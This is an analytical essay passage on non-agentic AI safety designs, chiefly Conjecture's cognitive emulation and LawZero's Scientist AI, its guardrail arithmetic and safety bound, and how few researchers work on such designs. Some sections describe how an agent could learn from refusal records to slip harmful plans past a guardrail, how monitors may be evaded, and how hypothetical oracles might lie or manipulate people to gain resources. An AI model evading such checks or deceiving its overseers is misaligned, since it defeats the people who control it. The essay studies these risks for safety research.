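Conjecture became more open about its tools in December 2024. In *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (2024), Leahy and his co-founder Gabriel Alfour argued that developers should treat AI as software they can take apart and test. They compared a language model to an old Oracle database so tangled that, by one former employee's account, every change required millions of tests. Oracle could at least test small pieces of its code separately, which nobody can do with the inside of a neural network.

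Their plan had five phases, and cognitive emulation was the last. The first was Tactics, an online platform where anyone could write and run small programs that call a language model. The researchers had found that poor infrastructure slowed them more than a lack of ideas did. The second was CTAC, their own programming language, designed to make such programs easier to control. One planned command would have a system review the record of its recent steps and comment on them. Leahy and Alfour called the language an early proof of concept.

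In the third phase, they would combine many simple programs into larger systems. They based this idea on Voyager, a research project in which GPT-4 played the video game Minecraft by writing short programs and saving them as skills for later use. People can read such programs before running them, pause them partway or study the record afterwards. But a system made of readable programs can still be hard to understand. Voyager wrote some sensible skills, such as one for making a chest, but it also cluttered its library with oddly narrow ones, including "catchFiveFishSafely".

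The fourth phase was for abilities that don't fit into short programs. Leahy and Alfour acknowledged that explicit reasoning is too slow for some tasks and that matters of style are painful to write out as instructions. They wanted to teach a model one piece of knowledge at a time, check how it generalised from each piece and undo any lesson that went wrong. Ideally they would have started with an "empty" language model, trained on patterns of language and reasoning but not on facts. That was too expensive for them, so they worked on further training of existing models, even though nobody knows everything those models already contain.

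Leahy and Alfour wrote that they had done a fair amount of work on the last two phases, but described cognitive emulation itself mostly as a future goal. One milestone would be to collect the tricks mathematicians use in proofs, many of them passed on by word of mouth, and turn them into reusable software. They wrote that a fuller account of human cognition and how to reproduce it would "have to wait for another day".

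Conjecture reported no performance measurements for a cognitive emulation system in its two 2023 proposals or the Roadmap, so the size of the approach's alignment tax is unknown. The Deep Blue analogy suggests that the tax could be very large, but it concerns a board game, and a system for checking insurance claims might lose much less performance. Even a small test would have helped. For example, Conjecture could have given the same hundred office tasks to a set of Tactics programs and to the language model behind them, and recorded the errors and staff time for each.

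The Roadmap was clearer than the original proposal about its dependence on politics. Leahy and Alfour wrote that their plan assumed a sensible choice not to go straight for superintelligence, and they referred readers to *A Narrow Path*, a separate policy plan, for the details of that choice. Cognitive emulation had become a design for a high-coordination world, where nobody is allowed to build the systems that would overtake it.

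In the spring of 2025, the newest articles on Conjecture's website were still the Roadmap and two December tutorials on making simple games with Tactics. Leahy announced in March 2026 that Conjecture was winding down. He became US director of ControlAI, a campaign group that since mid-2025 has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and congressional staff on the case for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence.

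Conjecture's end is weak evidence that customers prefer agents to cognitive emulations, since at the time of the Roadmap the company still had no complete emulation to sell. It shows how much an isolated agenda can depend on one company. If ControlAI gets its ban, governments and businesses will want capable systems that stay within known limits, which is what Conjecture set out to build. Whoever takes up the work will need the research that Conjecture kept private in 2023 and 2024, or will have to repeat it.

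## Scientist AI: a predictor trained to have no goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world and estimate what is true without pursuing goals of its own. In June 2025 Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and the most-cited living scientist, launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build it, as Booth reported in *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy* (2025). Bengio publishes his design and sets no limit on how intelligent the system may become, whereas Conjecture limited its systems to human ability and kept its methods secret.

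LawZero's *Research* page describes agency as a combination of intelligence, the pursuit of goals, and affordances, which are the ways a system can affect the world. LawZero wants to increase intelligence and restrict the other two. In an April 2026 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Bengio compared the resulting system to a climate model, which gives the same answer whether or not people then use it foolishly.

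### Sorting facts from claims

Language models first learn by predicting how a text continues, so they learn to write as people do, including people who flatter, lie or fight for their own survival. Bengio believes that today's models pick up unintended goals from this imitation, and that companies make the problem worse by then rewarding the answers people like. The first step in his design addresses the imitation.

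Before training, software labels direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proved theorems as facts. It labels nearly everything else as a claim that somebody made, with the source and date attached. If a Flat Earth Society page states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, the training data contain only the true statement that the page made this claim in 2025. The system must estimate how probable the claim is. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compared the system to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

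*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out what the sorting must achieve but doesn't provide a finished method. Developing one could take a lot of work, because the method has to handle the same enormous text collections that other developers use.

### The Predictor

The core of the system is the Predictor, a neural network that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, to which the Predictor assigns a probability of 0.05. A language model instead calculates the probability of the next word, so it can give a high probability to a false sentence that people often write.

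The Predictor's target is the probability that a perfect reasoner would assign to a statement using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities from evidence. The reasoner starts with prior probabilities for different causal accounts of the world, giving simpler accounts higher probabilities, and updates them using the training data. The target is written P(y | x, D), the probability of the statement y given the question's context x and the training data D.

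Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 1%, and a blogger would make it 90% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false. When the blogger makes the claim, its probability rises to 0.009/(0.009 + 0.297), or about 3%. A system trained to imitate the blogger would instead repeat the claim.

Nobody can do the exact calculation for most questions, so the network learns to approximate it. For harder questions, a component called the Explainer proposes sets of intermediate statements. The Predictor estimates how probable each statement is, and the system averages over several of these sets. Users can read the statements, as they could with the trace that Conjecture wanted, but each probability still comes from a network that nobody can fully explain.

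Verified facts are plentiful in mathematics and programming but scarce in politics and psychology. The design therefore requires the Explainer to include "X is true" among the possible explanations whenever the data record somebody claiming X. This forces the network to put a probability on every such claim, even in subjects where nobody has checked any. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, could imagine this either working well or failing outside the hard sciences. Bengio replied that the likely failure is a lack of confidence, with probabilities far from both 0 and 1. That would be reasonably safe, but few customers would pay for an adviser that puts every question about people near 50%. Bengio and colleagues treat the extension from science to other subjects as an assumption that still needs testing.

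### No reward for consequences

LawZero explains why an accurate forecaster can still be dangerous with the example of a footballer who has to forecast his own team's match. He can easily be right by predicting defeat and then playing badly. Similarly, an AI system may learn to influence events if training rewards it for how well its forecasts turn out.

Bengio thinks earlier researchers assumed that oracles would be trained this way. An oracle that learned to maximise its future accuracy might lie to people to get more computers. It might also set people against each other, because a world without people is easier to predict. Armstrong and O'Rorke looked for ways to stop an oracle from benefiting when people read its answers. LawZero wants to train an oracle that never develops a preference about what people do.

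LawZero's rule for achieving this is consequence-invariance, meaning nothing in training may depend on what happens after the Predictor gives an answer. Developers train the Predictor on a fixed collection of past data and score it on how well its probabilities explain that data. They can't use reinforcement learning to reward it for results in the world, or compare saved versions after release and keep the one whose forecasts did best. If people later see what followed from an answer, they can add that observation to the data for a new training run, as they would any other fact.

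The Predictor can still estimate the consequences of its own answers when asked. Suppose so many voters trust its election forecasts that whichever candidate it names will win, so either forecast would be accurate. The Predictor estimates what would follow from publishing each one, and separate code chooses between them using rules that people have written and checked.

Consequence-invariance creates a commercial disadvantage that LawZero doesn't discuss. Software companies often release two variants of a product and keep the one customers prefer. Doing this with the Predictor would select it for its effect on people, which consequence-invariance rules out, so its developers would have to give up a cheap and familiar way of improving it.

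### A worked example of the guardrail

LawZero calls the ordinary code around the Predictor a scaffold. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold gets two more estimates from the Predictor, the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and the probability of the same harm if it isn't. If the first exceeds the second by more than a set threshold, the scaffold withholds the answer. The same check can act as a guardrail on another system's actions.

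Suppose a coding agent proposes to delete a folder of old files. The Predictor estimates the risk of serious harm, such as the loss of customers' records, at 4% if the agent deletes the folder and 1% if it doesn't. The excess risk is 3 percentage points. If the company has set its threshold at 2 points, the guardrail blocks the deletion, and the agent has to find another way or ask a person.

The example uses percentage points for simplicity, but the 2026 design measures the difference in log-odds, which are ln(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p. Log-odds rise steeply when a very small risk becomes several times larger.

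| Risk without the action | Risk with the action | Difference in points | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 3 | 1.42 |
| 50% | 53% | 3 | 0.12 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.09 | 2.30 |

With a log-odds threshold of 1, the guardrail would still block the deletion. It would also block the action in the last row, which makes a rare disaster ten times as likely but would pass under a threshold of 2 points. It would allow the action in the middle row, which is harder to defend because that action adds as much absolute risk as the deletion.

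The comparison also assumes that doing nothing is the cautious choice. If the disk is nearly full and a hospital's booking system will crash unless somebody frees space, refusing to delete files is dangerous too. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such cases need separate analysis.

They also point out that a series of acceptable steps can add up to an unacceptable risk. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, each of which raises the log-odds of harm by 0.5. Every step stays below a threshold of 1, but if the increases add up, they take the risk from 1% to about 60%. One remedy would be to cap the total risk the agent may add over a task, but they leave the details to later work.

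### What the safety result establishes

The 2026 safety result concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it, even with its own guardrail in place, would raise the risk of a specified harm by more than a set limit compared with withholding every answer.

Training starts from a random network and changes it in many small steps. At each step the network's loss measures how far its answers are from the honest target. Bengio and colleagues group all possible networks into narrow bands of similar loss and prove that, at every step of training,

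P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any band before training, when the networks are random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

The case for a small R is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. For example, a mental-health chatbot could gradually harm 100 users only if its guardrail missed the danger at about 100 points in each user's conversations, or about 10,000 in total. If 1% of the networks in a band made any given one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. The case for a small C is that nothing in training rewards harm, so training could favour dangerous networks only by accident.

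Bengio and colleagues call the chatbot figure illustrative and note that the proof doesn't assume independence. But the figure is so tiny because it treats the errors as independent. If a network has learned a mistaken idea of emotional dependence, it may make all 10,000 errors for the same reason, and the share of such networks could be closer to 1% than to 10^−20,000. Bengio and colleagues accept that such a systematic misunderstanding would be dangerous but argue that it should be rare.

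The proof takes only a few lines because most of the result follows from the assumption that C is limited. In practice, researchers can't calculate C or R directly. They could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous networks in one band, but failing to find any wouldn't confirm the claim. The result is still useful to critics, who can now argue about two defined quantities and look for counterexamples.

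A simpler result does not need the assumption about C. If a guardrail using perfectly honest probabilities would be good enough, then a Predictor that gets close enough to its target will be safe too. This covers a fully trained Predictor but not dangerous ones that might arise during training.

The result doesn't cover several risks. People could misuse an honest Predictor, or it could make mistakes because it lacks data or computation. The designers might choose the wrong harms to guard against. The result applies to one Predictor at a time, so it doesn't establish that several would be safe together, and it doesn't cover agents built on top of one. It also leaves open whether the network could hold knowledge that never appears in its written explanations, though a Predictor that used such knowledge to cause harm would still have to make coordinated errors that, according to the argument,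 are rare.

### Guarding other companies' agents

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that AI companies take excessive risks because they don't know how to stay competitive and also have strong safety guarantees. He said most companies would adopt a method that offered both. Wiblin added that this would depend on the cost.

The disadvantage is easiest to accept when the Predictor serves as a guardrail, because one company can add it without waiting for its rivals, which suits a world with little coordination. Bengio also thinks companies are more likely to accept an addition to their current systems than a replacement, because fierce competition leaves them little attention for anything new.

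A guardrail requires extra computation. Wiblin estimated that a Predictor as capable as the agent would double the computation needed, since it means building two models. Bengio called this roughly right, though he thinks a guardrail may need less because it specialises in predicting harm. But he warned that an agent more intelligent than its guardrail could find ways around it, so a guardrail that uses less computation may be weaker.

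For many companies, the relevant alternative to a Predictor is the monitor they already use. Some monitors are small networks that a capable agent might evade. Others are full-sized language models, which may cost as much to run as a Predictor and may share the agent's faults. Wiblin gave the example of Anthropic, which was using its model Mythos to monitor Mythos. A Predictor would not necessarily cost more to run, but someone would have to train it first, whereas Anthropic already had Mythos.

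Mistaken refusals are another drawback, and they accumulate over long tasks. If a guardrail wrongly blocks one harmless action in 200, an agent on a 200-step task has a 63% chance of at least one mistaken block. Each time, the agent might need to take a short detour or wait until someone comes to work in the morning. A company can raise the threshold to reduce these blocks, but then more harmful actions get through.

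The protection is also weakest where another company trains the agent. If the training data includes records of the guardrail's refusals, the agent may learn which harmful plans pass. If the guardrail misses one harmful plan in 1,000, an agent that tries 3,000 harmful plans has about a 95% chance of getting at least one through. Bengio said that a completely adversarial case "is hopeless", because no guardrail is perfect. The Predictor can help by reporting how reliable each estimate is, so that the guardrail refuses when an estimate is unreliable. The agent's developer would also have to keep records of refusals out of the agent's training, which LawZero cannot enforce.

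### Helping scientists

Bengio and colleagues also want scientists to use the Predictor directly, to generate hypotheses and choose experiments. Gwern had argued that a system that can't act learns less because it can't choose its own data. Bengio replies, as Karnofsky had earlier, that the system can tell people which data to collect.

The calculation uses information gain, the amount by which an experiment is expected to reduce uncertainty. Suppose two theories about a disease are equally probable. The first experiment has a 90% chance of a positive result if one theory is true and a 10% chance if the other is. It reduces the uncertainty by an average of 0.53 bits, out of the one bit needed to settle the question. A second experiment, with chances of 60% and 40%, reduces it by only 0.03 bits. The first is about 18 times as informative, and a good Predictor could work this out before anyone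 runs either experiment.

People, or machines they control, then have to run the experiment. As with the oracle's drug trial, the delay matters little where experiments are slow, so in cell biology this answer nearly removes the alignment tax. In AI research, a test may take only minutes, so the burden shifts to the staff who have to keep up.

This is awkward for the third use in the 2025 paper, helping researchers build more intelligent AI safely. Leike's argument that alignment research can tolerate a large alignment tax still applies, but the research would have to finish before less careful developers built something dangerous.

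Readers of the interview disagreed about how far honest advice would help. One hoped that people could ask a slightly superhuman Scientist AI whether a plan for aligning its successor would fail. If it gave an 88.5% chance of disaster, they could drop the plan. Another expected that many developers would never ask, or would ask only how to build superintelligence, and that more cautious developers would then follow the bad plan anyway to avoid losing the race. The second reader has the stronger argument, at least without an agreement. Developers already race despite warnings they partly believe, and a more accurate warning wouldn't change what their rivals do.

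### Accuracy and safety from the same training

Bengio and colleagues claimed in 2025 that Scientist AI would get both safer and more accurate with more computation, whereas many researchers worry that AI systems become harder to control as they become more capable. Scientist AI's training has a single best solution, the honest probabilities, and more computation should bring the network closer to it. More data should also help by improving the evidence behind those probabilities. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as "no trade-off between accuracy and safety".

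If the claim is right, it removes one possible part of the alignment tax, because developers would never have to make the Predictor less accurate to make it safer. But the claim covers only different versions of the Predictor, not rival systems. Scientist AI could still need three times as much computation as a rival to reach the same accuracy, or it could match the rival's accuracy but be unable to do the same work.

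The argument that the Predictor will be accurate assumes enough data and computation, and nobody knows how much is enough. Bengio and colleagues note that the error rate may not fall steadily as data and computation increase. A company could therefore double its spending and get a worse Predictor for a time.

Bengio expects much of the cost to be the same as for ordinary models. Scientist AI could use the same raw data and kinds of network, along with any improvements other laboratories make to them. Only the training objective and data preparation differ. But the present guarantees apply only if developers train the Predictor from scratch, so a company that already has a good language model would have to pay for a second full training run. Continuing to train the existing model on the new objective would be much cheaper, but without the guarantees.

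Bengio thinks Scientist AI could be more capable than ordinary models of the same size, because it would have to reason in consistent steps and would look for causes, which tend to stay the same when circumstances change. Wiblin was sceptical, because companies would surely invest more in the idea if it made their products better. Bengio replied that companies didn't yet understand it, since he had not published the mathematics, and that competition kept them focused on small improvements to what they already had. Their lack of interest in April 2026 is weak evidence against the design, but an experiment with small models could test Bengio's prediction fairly cheaply.

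### Building an agent around the Predictor

Wiblin wrote that, until recently, the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI was that "the world wants agents". A reader of the interview illustrated this by comparing a company that has a superhuman business adviser with one staffed entirely by superhuman workers. The second company would get more done, even if the adviser knew just as much as the workers.

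More recently, Bengio and colleagues have proposed building an agent from the Predictor by putting any agency into explicit code that people can audit. The code might list possible actions, use the Predictor to estimate the probability that each would achieve the user's goal, reject those with too high a risk of harm, and carry out the best remaining one. It could also search databases or run programs, as long as the results are used only to improve the Predictor's answer and training never rewards the Predictor for how its searches affect the world.

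The whole system is an agent. The Predictor inside it is still non-agentic, which may make the system easier to inspect than an ordinary agent, since people can read the goal and the rules for choosing actions in the code. But this approach meets the competitiveness objection by giving customers an agent after all. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the next stage of his research is an agent with the same kind of safety guarantees, and that he regretted having put so much emphasis on the non-agentic part.

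The change also brings back some of the danger. Code that searches thousands of actions for the one with the best score will tend to find actions that the Predictor has scored wrongly, even though the Predictor has no goals. Bengio suggests training one network to both propose actions and estimate their harm, and keeping the proposals from being optimised in areas where the harm estimates are uncertain. This is more promising than guarding an agent that someone else trained. However, the published safety result doesn't cover it, and Bengio and colleagues explicitly leave the design of such agents to later work.

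If an agent of this kind considered 20 actions at each step and needed one estimate of success and one of harm for each action, it would make 40 estimates before acting. A network trained to propose good actions directly would need fewer estimates, and Bengio intends to train one. He expects the agentic version to need about as much computation and as large a network as the best models of its day, and he said LawZero could not afford that by itself.

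The Predictor would also have to learn practical skills without reinforcement learning aimed at results in the world, the method developers used to turn knowledgeable but clumsy language models into useful agents. When Wiblin asked whether a Predictor would struggle even to use a web page, Bengio answered that it could learn from records of what other agents did and what happened next. This should work for web pages, because companies have many such records. It is less certain to work for tasks that no recorded agent has completed, whereas an ordinary agent can keep trying until something works. The ability a developer would lose by giving up this trial and error may be the largest unknown in the design's alignment tax.

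### No measurements yet, and how much money there is

Nobody has reported how a Scientist AI's performance compares with a frontier model's. LawZero's research page listed no such result in late November 2026. The page included an experiment in which existing language models could often detect when researchers had interfered with their internal activity, but that experiment doesn't test the new design. Bengio and colleagues also leave testing their main assumptions to future work.

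In April 2026, Bengio described two experiments he wanted to run. In the first, LawZero would train a small model from scratch, probably with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and compare its honesty and ability with those of an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data. In the second, it would continue training a larger existing model on the new objective and see whether deception falls while ability stays the same. But even a little further training on anything lowered the benchmark scores of most open models LawZero had tried, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to the benchmarks. A lower score in the second experiment might therefore have nothing to do with Scientist AI.

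Critics also argue, as Wiblin reported, that leading models are advancing so fast, and cost so much to match, that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter. Bengio plans to have something usable at every stage, beginning with a rough guardrail that doesn't meet all the mathematical conditions. He hopes this would reduce the danger enough to allow time for the full design. The guardrail could do so by preventing accidents, but it wouldn't slow the companies down. If it made agents look safe, it might even encourage companies to release more powerful ones sooner.

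LawZero started with about US$30 million from backers including the Future of Life Institute, Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences, according to Weights & Biases' *Yoshua Bengio launches a non-profit 'LawZero'*. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* gives $40 million, which is about the same if the Canadian magazine means Canadian dollars. The total had passed US$35 million by August 2025, and Bengio gave about the same figure in April 2026, when he was negotiating with several governments. In September 2026, Canada and Germany offered up to C$300 million, a little over US$200 million.

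By comparison, *Fortune* reported in October 2026 that Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, planned up to $205 billion of capital spending for that year. At that rate, Alphabet would spend the equivalent of C$300 million about every nine hours. Much of that money goes into data centres that also run its other products, so the gap in research budgets is smaller, but still very large.

Bengio thinks hundreds of millions of dollars are enough to demonstrate the idea, but that training a full-sized model from scratch would cost billions. He hopes a successful demonstration would persuade companies to pay for it, though he would prefer a coalition of governments to fund the most advanced AI and control it jointly, under a treaty that its members could verify. He also expects governments to be more willing to regulate once they can see a safe and capable system, because they would be less afraid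 of falling behind other countries. Canada and Germany have offered money before such a demonstration exists and without any agreement that developers will use the result.

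## Why these designs attracted few researchers

If the demand for competitiveness has steered researchers away from non-agentic designs, few people should be working on them, and those who chose other work should mention competitiveness among their reasons. There are rough counts of how many people work on these designs, but it is much harder to find researchers' stated reasons for choosing other work.

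### Counting the people

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* covers work up to 30 November 2025 and estimates the number of full-time-equivalent staff for most of the research agendas it lists. It estimates 1–10 for Scientist AI and 10–100 for guaranteed-safe AI, a family of proposals in which an AI system's outputs come with a guarantee that they meet a formal safety specification.

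Other agendas were much larger. Between 100 and 200 people worked on reverse engineering neural networks. More than 100 worked on safeguards, such as monitors that block harmful outputs while a model is in use. More than 500 worked "in some sense" on iterative alignment, which adjusts a model's behaviour by rewarding or correcting its outputs.

These staff numbers are outsiders' guesses, and the reviewers did not explain how they arrived at them. They spent about two hours on each agenda, used only public information and said they were specialists in almost none of the work they covered. Ten friends read the draft, and the reviewers then asked 50 safety researchers for a quick check, but some errors remained. A reader from AE Studio, a company with its own entry, pointed out that the titles of all three papers in that entry were invented. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024)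 put one group at 1–10 people, and a researcher in the group later corrected the figure to two.

The 2025 list has 74 agendas, apart from its entries for individual companies. Sixty have a single figure or a range with both ends, and these add up to between 842 and 2,572 people. Eleven, including debate, have no estimate of their own. Adding the minimum for iterative alignment and for three agendas marked "100+" raises the lower total to 1,642. If Scientist AI had its full ten people and every other agenda had its minimum, Scientist AI's share would be 0.6%. Some people appear under several agendas, so the real total is smaller, but even if everyone else appeared twice, the share would be about 1.2%.

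Counting papers involves less guesswork and gives a similar result. Arb Research listed 33 papers under reverse engineering, five under guaranteed-safe AI and two under Scientist AI. One of the Scientist AI papers was about AI systems that automate research, a different subject with a similar name.

The staff estimate for Scientist AI may now be too low. The reviewers named LawZero under guaranteed-safe AI, so they may have counted some of its staff there, and the review predates the large offer from Canada and Germany in 2026.

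Oracles, AI services, microscope AI, STEM AI and the predictors that Hubinger and colleagues proposed have no entries. Conjecture's cognitive software appears only in a list of projects with no public output that year.

Oracles are absent partly because of how the research is classified. In *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* (2023), the first edition of the same review, Gavin put oracle AI in a "graveyard" of old agendas, but added that it was "not dead so much as ~everything LLM [large language model] falls under its purview". On that view, anyone who makes a chatbot more honest is doing oracle research. In 2025, 20–40 people were looking for ways to extract information that a model has but doesn't output, and 10–50 were building lie detectors for models. Both kinds of work would help people trust an oracle. Far fewer people were trying to build a powerful system that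 would stay limited to giving answers.

| Agenda | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive emulation, later cognitive software | about 11 | 1–10 | no public output |
| Scientist AI | no entry | part of guaranteed-safe AI | 1–10 |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | about 6, in two entries | 10–50 | 10–100 |
| Reverse engineering of networks | about 80 | over 100 | 100–200 |
| Iterative alignment | about 1,000 | over 1,000 | over 500 |

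Small changes between editions are weak evidence of real changes in staffing. Arb Research estimated that the field was growing by about 20% a year, so iterative alignment is very unlikely to have lost half its staff, and the reviewers probably counted differently. Some of the work behind Scientist AI predates 2025, since *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* included Bengio's work under guaranteed-safe AI. The growth of guaranteed-safe AI and the disappearance of cognitive emulation are easier to believe.

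Gavin also found two smaller efforts in 2023. About six people were working on ways for alignment researchers to use language models without handing tasks to autonomous agents. One person, with $33,200 in funding, was studying how to remove a predictor's incentive to influence the events it predicts. Neither has its own entry in 2025.

Systems meant to stay non-agentic are therefore neglected in the sense that few people work on them. That does not settle whether more people should.

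### What funders and companies asked for

Researchers need salaries, so a shortage of them may begin with what funders and employers want to pay for. In its *TAIS RFP* (2025), Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) sought proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research. None was specifically about building non-agentic systems.

Open Philanthropy marked seven areas as favourites, including jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to break its developer's rules) and control evaluations (tests of whether safeguards would hold if a model tried to sabotage its developers). It preferred jailbreak work that applied to agents, because it is easier to tell that a system is competently pursuing a bad goal when it acts over many steps.

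Some non-agentic work could have fitted into other research areas, such as the one on models that do more of their reasoning in readable text. As an example for that area, Open Philanthropy suggested joining small AIs, each trained on a narrow task, into a more general system whose parts communicate in ordinary language. This resembles Drexler's services, though the purpose was to make reasoning visible.

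A team that wanted to train a small Scientist AI would probably have had to apply to Open Philanthropy under "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence", where competitiveness did count. Open Philanthropy preferred agendas with "some chance of being competitive with the current language model paradigm" in their use of computation, though it was also interested in less efficient ideas that offered new perspectives on avoiding the central risks. It set a high bar for the whole area because earlier attempts had failed to make clear progress, especially on efficiency, and because it might lack the expertise to recognise useful proposals. Applicants needed a strong research record and a convincing case that they could make progress.

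The funder also set a high bar for funding work on more transparent kinds of neural network, which it thought had attracted more interest than their tractability justified. It still saw value in studying simple, transparent models that were less capable than ordinary ones. It encouraged applicants to analyse how much harder it would be to match the best models' abilities using their approach. This added difficulty is part of the alignment tax.

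Coefficient Giving, one of the largest funders of safety research, said it preferred competitive designs but did not require them, and it was at least as concerned about tractability. It is also willing to fund more than its list suggests, since Arb Research names it among the funders of both Scientist AI and guaranteed-safe AI.

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* describes open problems that members of the company's alignment team thought important. These include measuring how capable and how well aligned models are, supervising systems that know more than their supervisors, and telling whether a model is being honest. The suggestions don't include a non-agentic design, and the team doesn't give competitiveness as a reason for any of its choices.

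But the team started by asking what research "AI developers will find useful" for making their future systems safe. A company that expects to build agents will find research on agents useful, whatever it thinks of oracles. Anthropic also wanted better monitors to screen another model's inputs and outputs. Scientist AI could do that job, but the team didn't recommend training a new kind of model for it. The team compared its list to a tasting menu, so it didn't necessarily reject the designs it left out.

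### The cases side by side

| Design | What users give up | Main objection | Reply | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Speed, wherever a person must carry out each step | Agents will win the customers, and an oracle may contain a hidden agent | An agreement to build only oracles would be easier to check | Chatbots filled the role, then became agents |
| Microscope AI | Any ability to act, plus specialists' time | People can't extract enough from a network | It may be enough for a few important decisions | Interpretability grew, mostly to check agents |
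| STEM AI | All work that requires understanding people | It can't help with alignment | New technology may be worth the sacrifice | General models learned science too |
| Predictor of human work | Anything beyond the best human teams | Careless rivals can skip the precautions | Developers already train predictors | Developers trained AI assistants instead |
| AI services | Nothing, according to Drexler | Unified agents will do better | Services can do every task and will come first | Interest fell when general models arrived |
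| Cognitive emulation | Probably a lot, but nobody measured it | It is too slow to catch up | Governments should restrain rivals | Conjecture began winding down in 2026 |
| Scientist AI | Unknown, perhaps learning by trial and error | Customers want agents | It can guard agents, or sit inside one | Few staff in 2025, much more money in 2026 |

A main objection to oracles, services, cognitive emulation and Scientist AI was that agents have an advantage over them. This had less to do with what happened to microscope AI, since neither Google DeepMind's team nor Anthropic's gave it as a reason for moving away from full reverse engineering.

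Competitiveness doesn't easily explain why predictors attracted few researchers. Anyone with a language model could try the method by writing careful prompts, and Hubinger and colleagues expected it to be competitive for a while, yet it still had no entry of its own by 2025. Drexler's services are also hard to explain this way, because his critics were disputing a forecast rather than a known alignment tax.

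Designs meant to be competitive have faded too. Gavin's graveyard includes Christiano's own approach, iterated amplification, which other methods had absorbed by 2023. Gavin also thought that the active agendas had changed completely in about five years. An agenda from 2018 or 2019 was therefore likely to be gone by 2023 however competitive it was, so the disappearance of a non-agentic one needs less explanation than it might seem to.

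Guaranteed-safe AI attracted people even though its alignment tax could be enormous. Its estimated staff grew from about six to somewhere between 10 and 100 in two years. In one version of the approach, before an AI system that runs a chemical plant could open a valve, it would have to supply a proof that the pressure will stay below a set limit, and a separate program would have to check the proof against a mathematical model of the plant. Somebody would first have to build the model and define the limit exactly. One plan from 2023 went much further and called for a detailed simulation of the world, which Gavin thought would take "unprecedented formalisation of physical situations".

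Guaranteed-safe AI received government money early. Gavin estimated the resources behind the world-simulation plan at very roughly £50 million in 2023, and its backers included the British government. Researchers could also work on separate pieces of the problem, such as getting AI to write software along with a proof that it meets its specification. This work is useful even if nobody ever models a chemical plant or the whole world.

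Researchers evidently still work on designs with a high or unknown alignment tax when they have funding and something to start on. The comparison is imperfect because companies might buy verified software long before the larger plan works, so parts of the agenda may be quite competitive. The estimate of 10–100 is also wide enough that the agenda may be barely larger than Scientist AI.

### Other reasons for the small numbers

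Small agendas are common throughout the field. Of the 63 agendas with a headcount estimate in 2025, 18 have ten people or fewer, and Scientist AI is the only non-agentic design among them. Several of the others are mathematical theories about agents. Another involves testing whether models can hide messages in their text, which would cost a developer very little. Researchers can start work on most of the large agendas immediately, using existing language models, and the big AI companies pay for much of the work.

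For most of their history, non-agentic designs gave researchers little to experiment on. When Karnofsky and Yudkowsky argued about tool AI in 2012, nobody had a system capable enough to test their claims. Drexler offered no prototype, Conjecture published no design for a cognitive emulation, and Bengio and colleagues published their safety result only in 2026. A doctoral student who needs results within a year has good reason to study jailbreaks, even with no opinion on what companies will adopt. The lack of ways to experiment can't explain what happened to the predictors, but it fits the other cases at least as well as the demand for competitiveness does.

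Some researchers, including Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares, doubted that a powerful system could stay non-agentic. Arb Research described critiques of Scientist AI as "hard to find" but suggested some, including *Predict-O-Matic*, a parable about a predictor that influences the events it forecasts. Someone persuaded by these arguments would avoid non-agentic designs even if a treaty removed every competitor. The number of researchers working on these designs therefore doesn't show whether others stayed away for this reason or because they thought the designs were safe but would never sell.

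Secrecy does little to explain why few researchers worked on designs other than Conjecture's, because the other proposals were public. Conjecture was secretive because of the race between developers, so competition did discourage research on its design, though not through the usual objection about competitiveness.

Which organizations employ safety researchers probably matters more. In 2023 Gavin estimated that about 60 people worked on safety at Anthropic, 40 at DeepMind and 30 on OpenAI's Superalignment project, compared with 11 on cognitive emulation. As these companies began selling agents, their safety staff regularly had urgent problems with agents to solve. An employee who wanted to spend a year on oracles would have had to explain why those problems could wait.

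Companies don't control everything their researchers do. Arb Research quotes Altman as saying of researchers, "they're going to work on what they're going to work on". But an employee who is free to choose a topic may still need a colleague's help or a lot of computation, and both are easier to get for work that improves the next product.

Outside the companies, these projects are often too big for researchers to take on. Gavin described the nonprofit FAR AI as doing research, such as prototypes of moonshots, that is too big for academics and independent researchers but doesn't entirely suit the companies' interests. Scientist AI fits this description well. Even the smaller of Bengio's planned experiments involves training a language model from scratch, which few university groups can afford at a useful scale.

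Jobs are concentrated at companies that build agents partly because of competition, since customers want agents. Competition therefore affects research through hiring and budgets, whether or not anyone accepts the competitiveness premise. A funder could change that by paying for posts elsewhere, but those posts would be harder to fill if researchers are staying away because they find the premise convincing.

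### What people gave as their reasons

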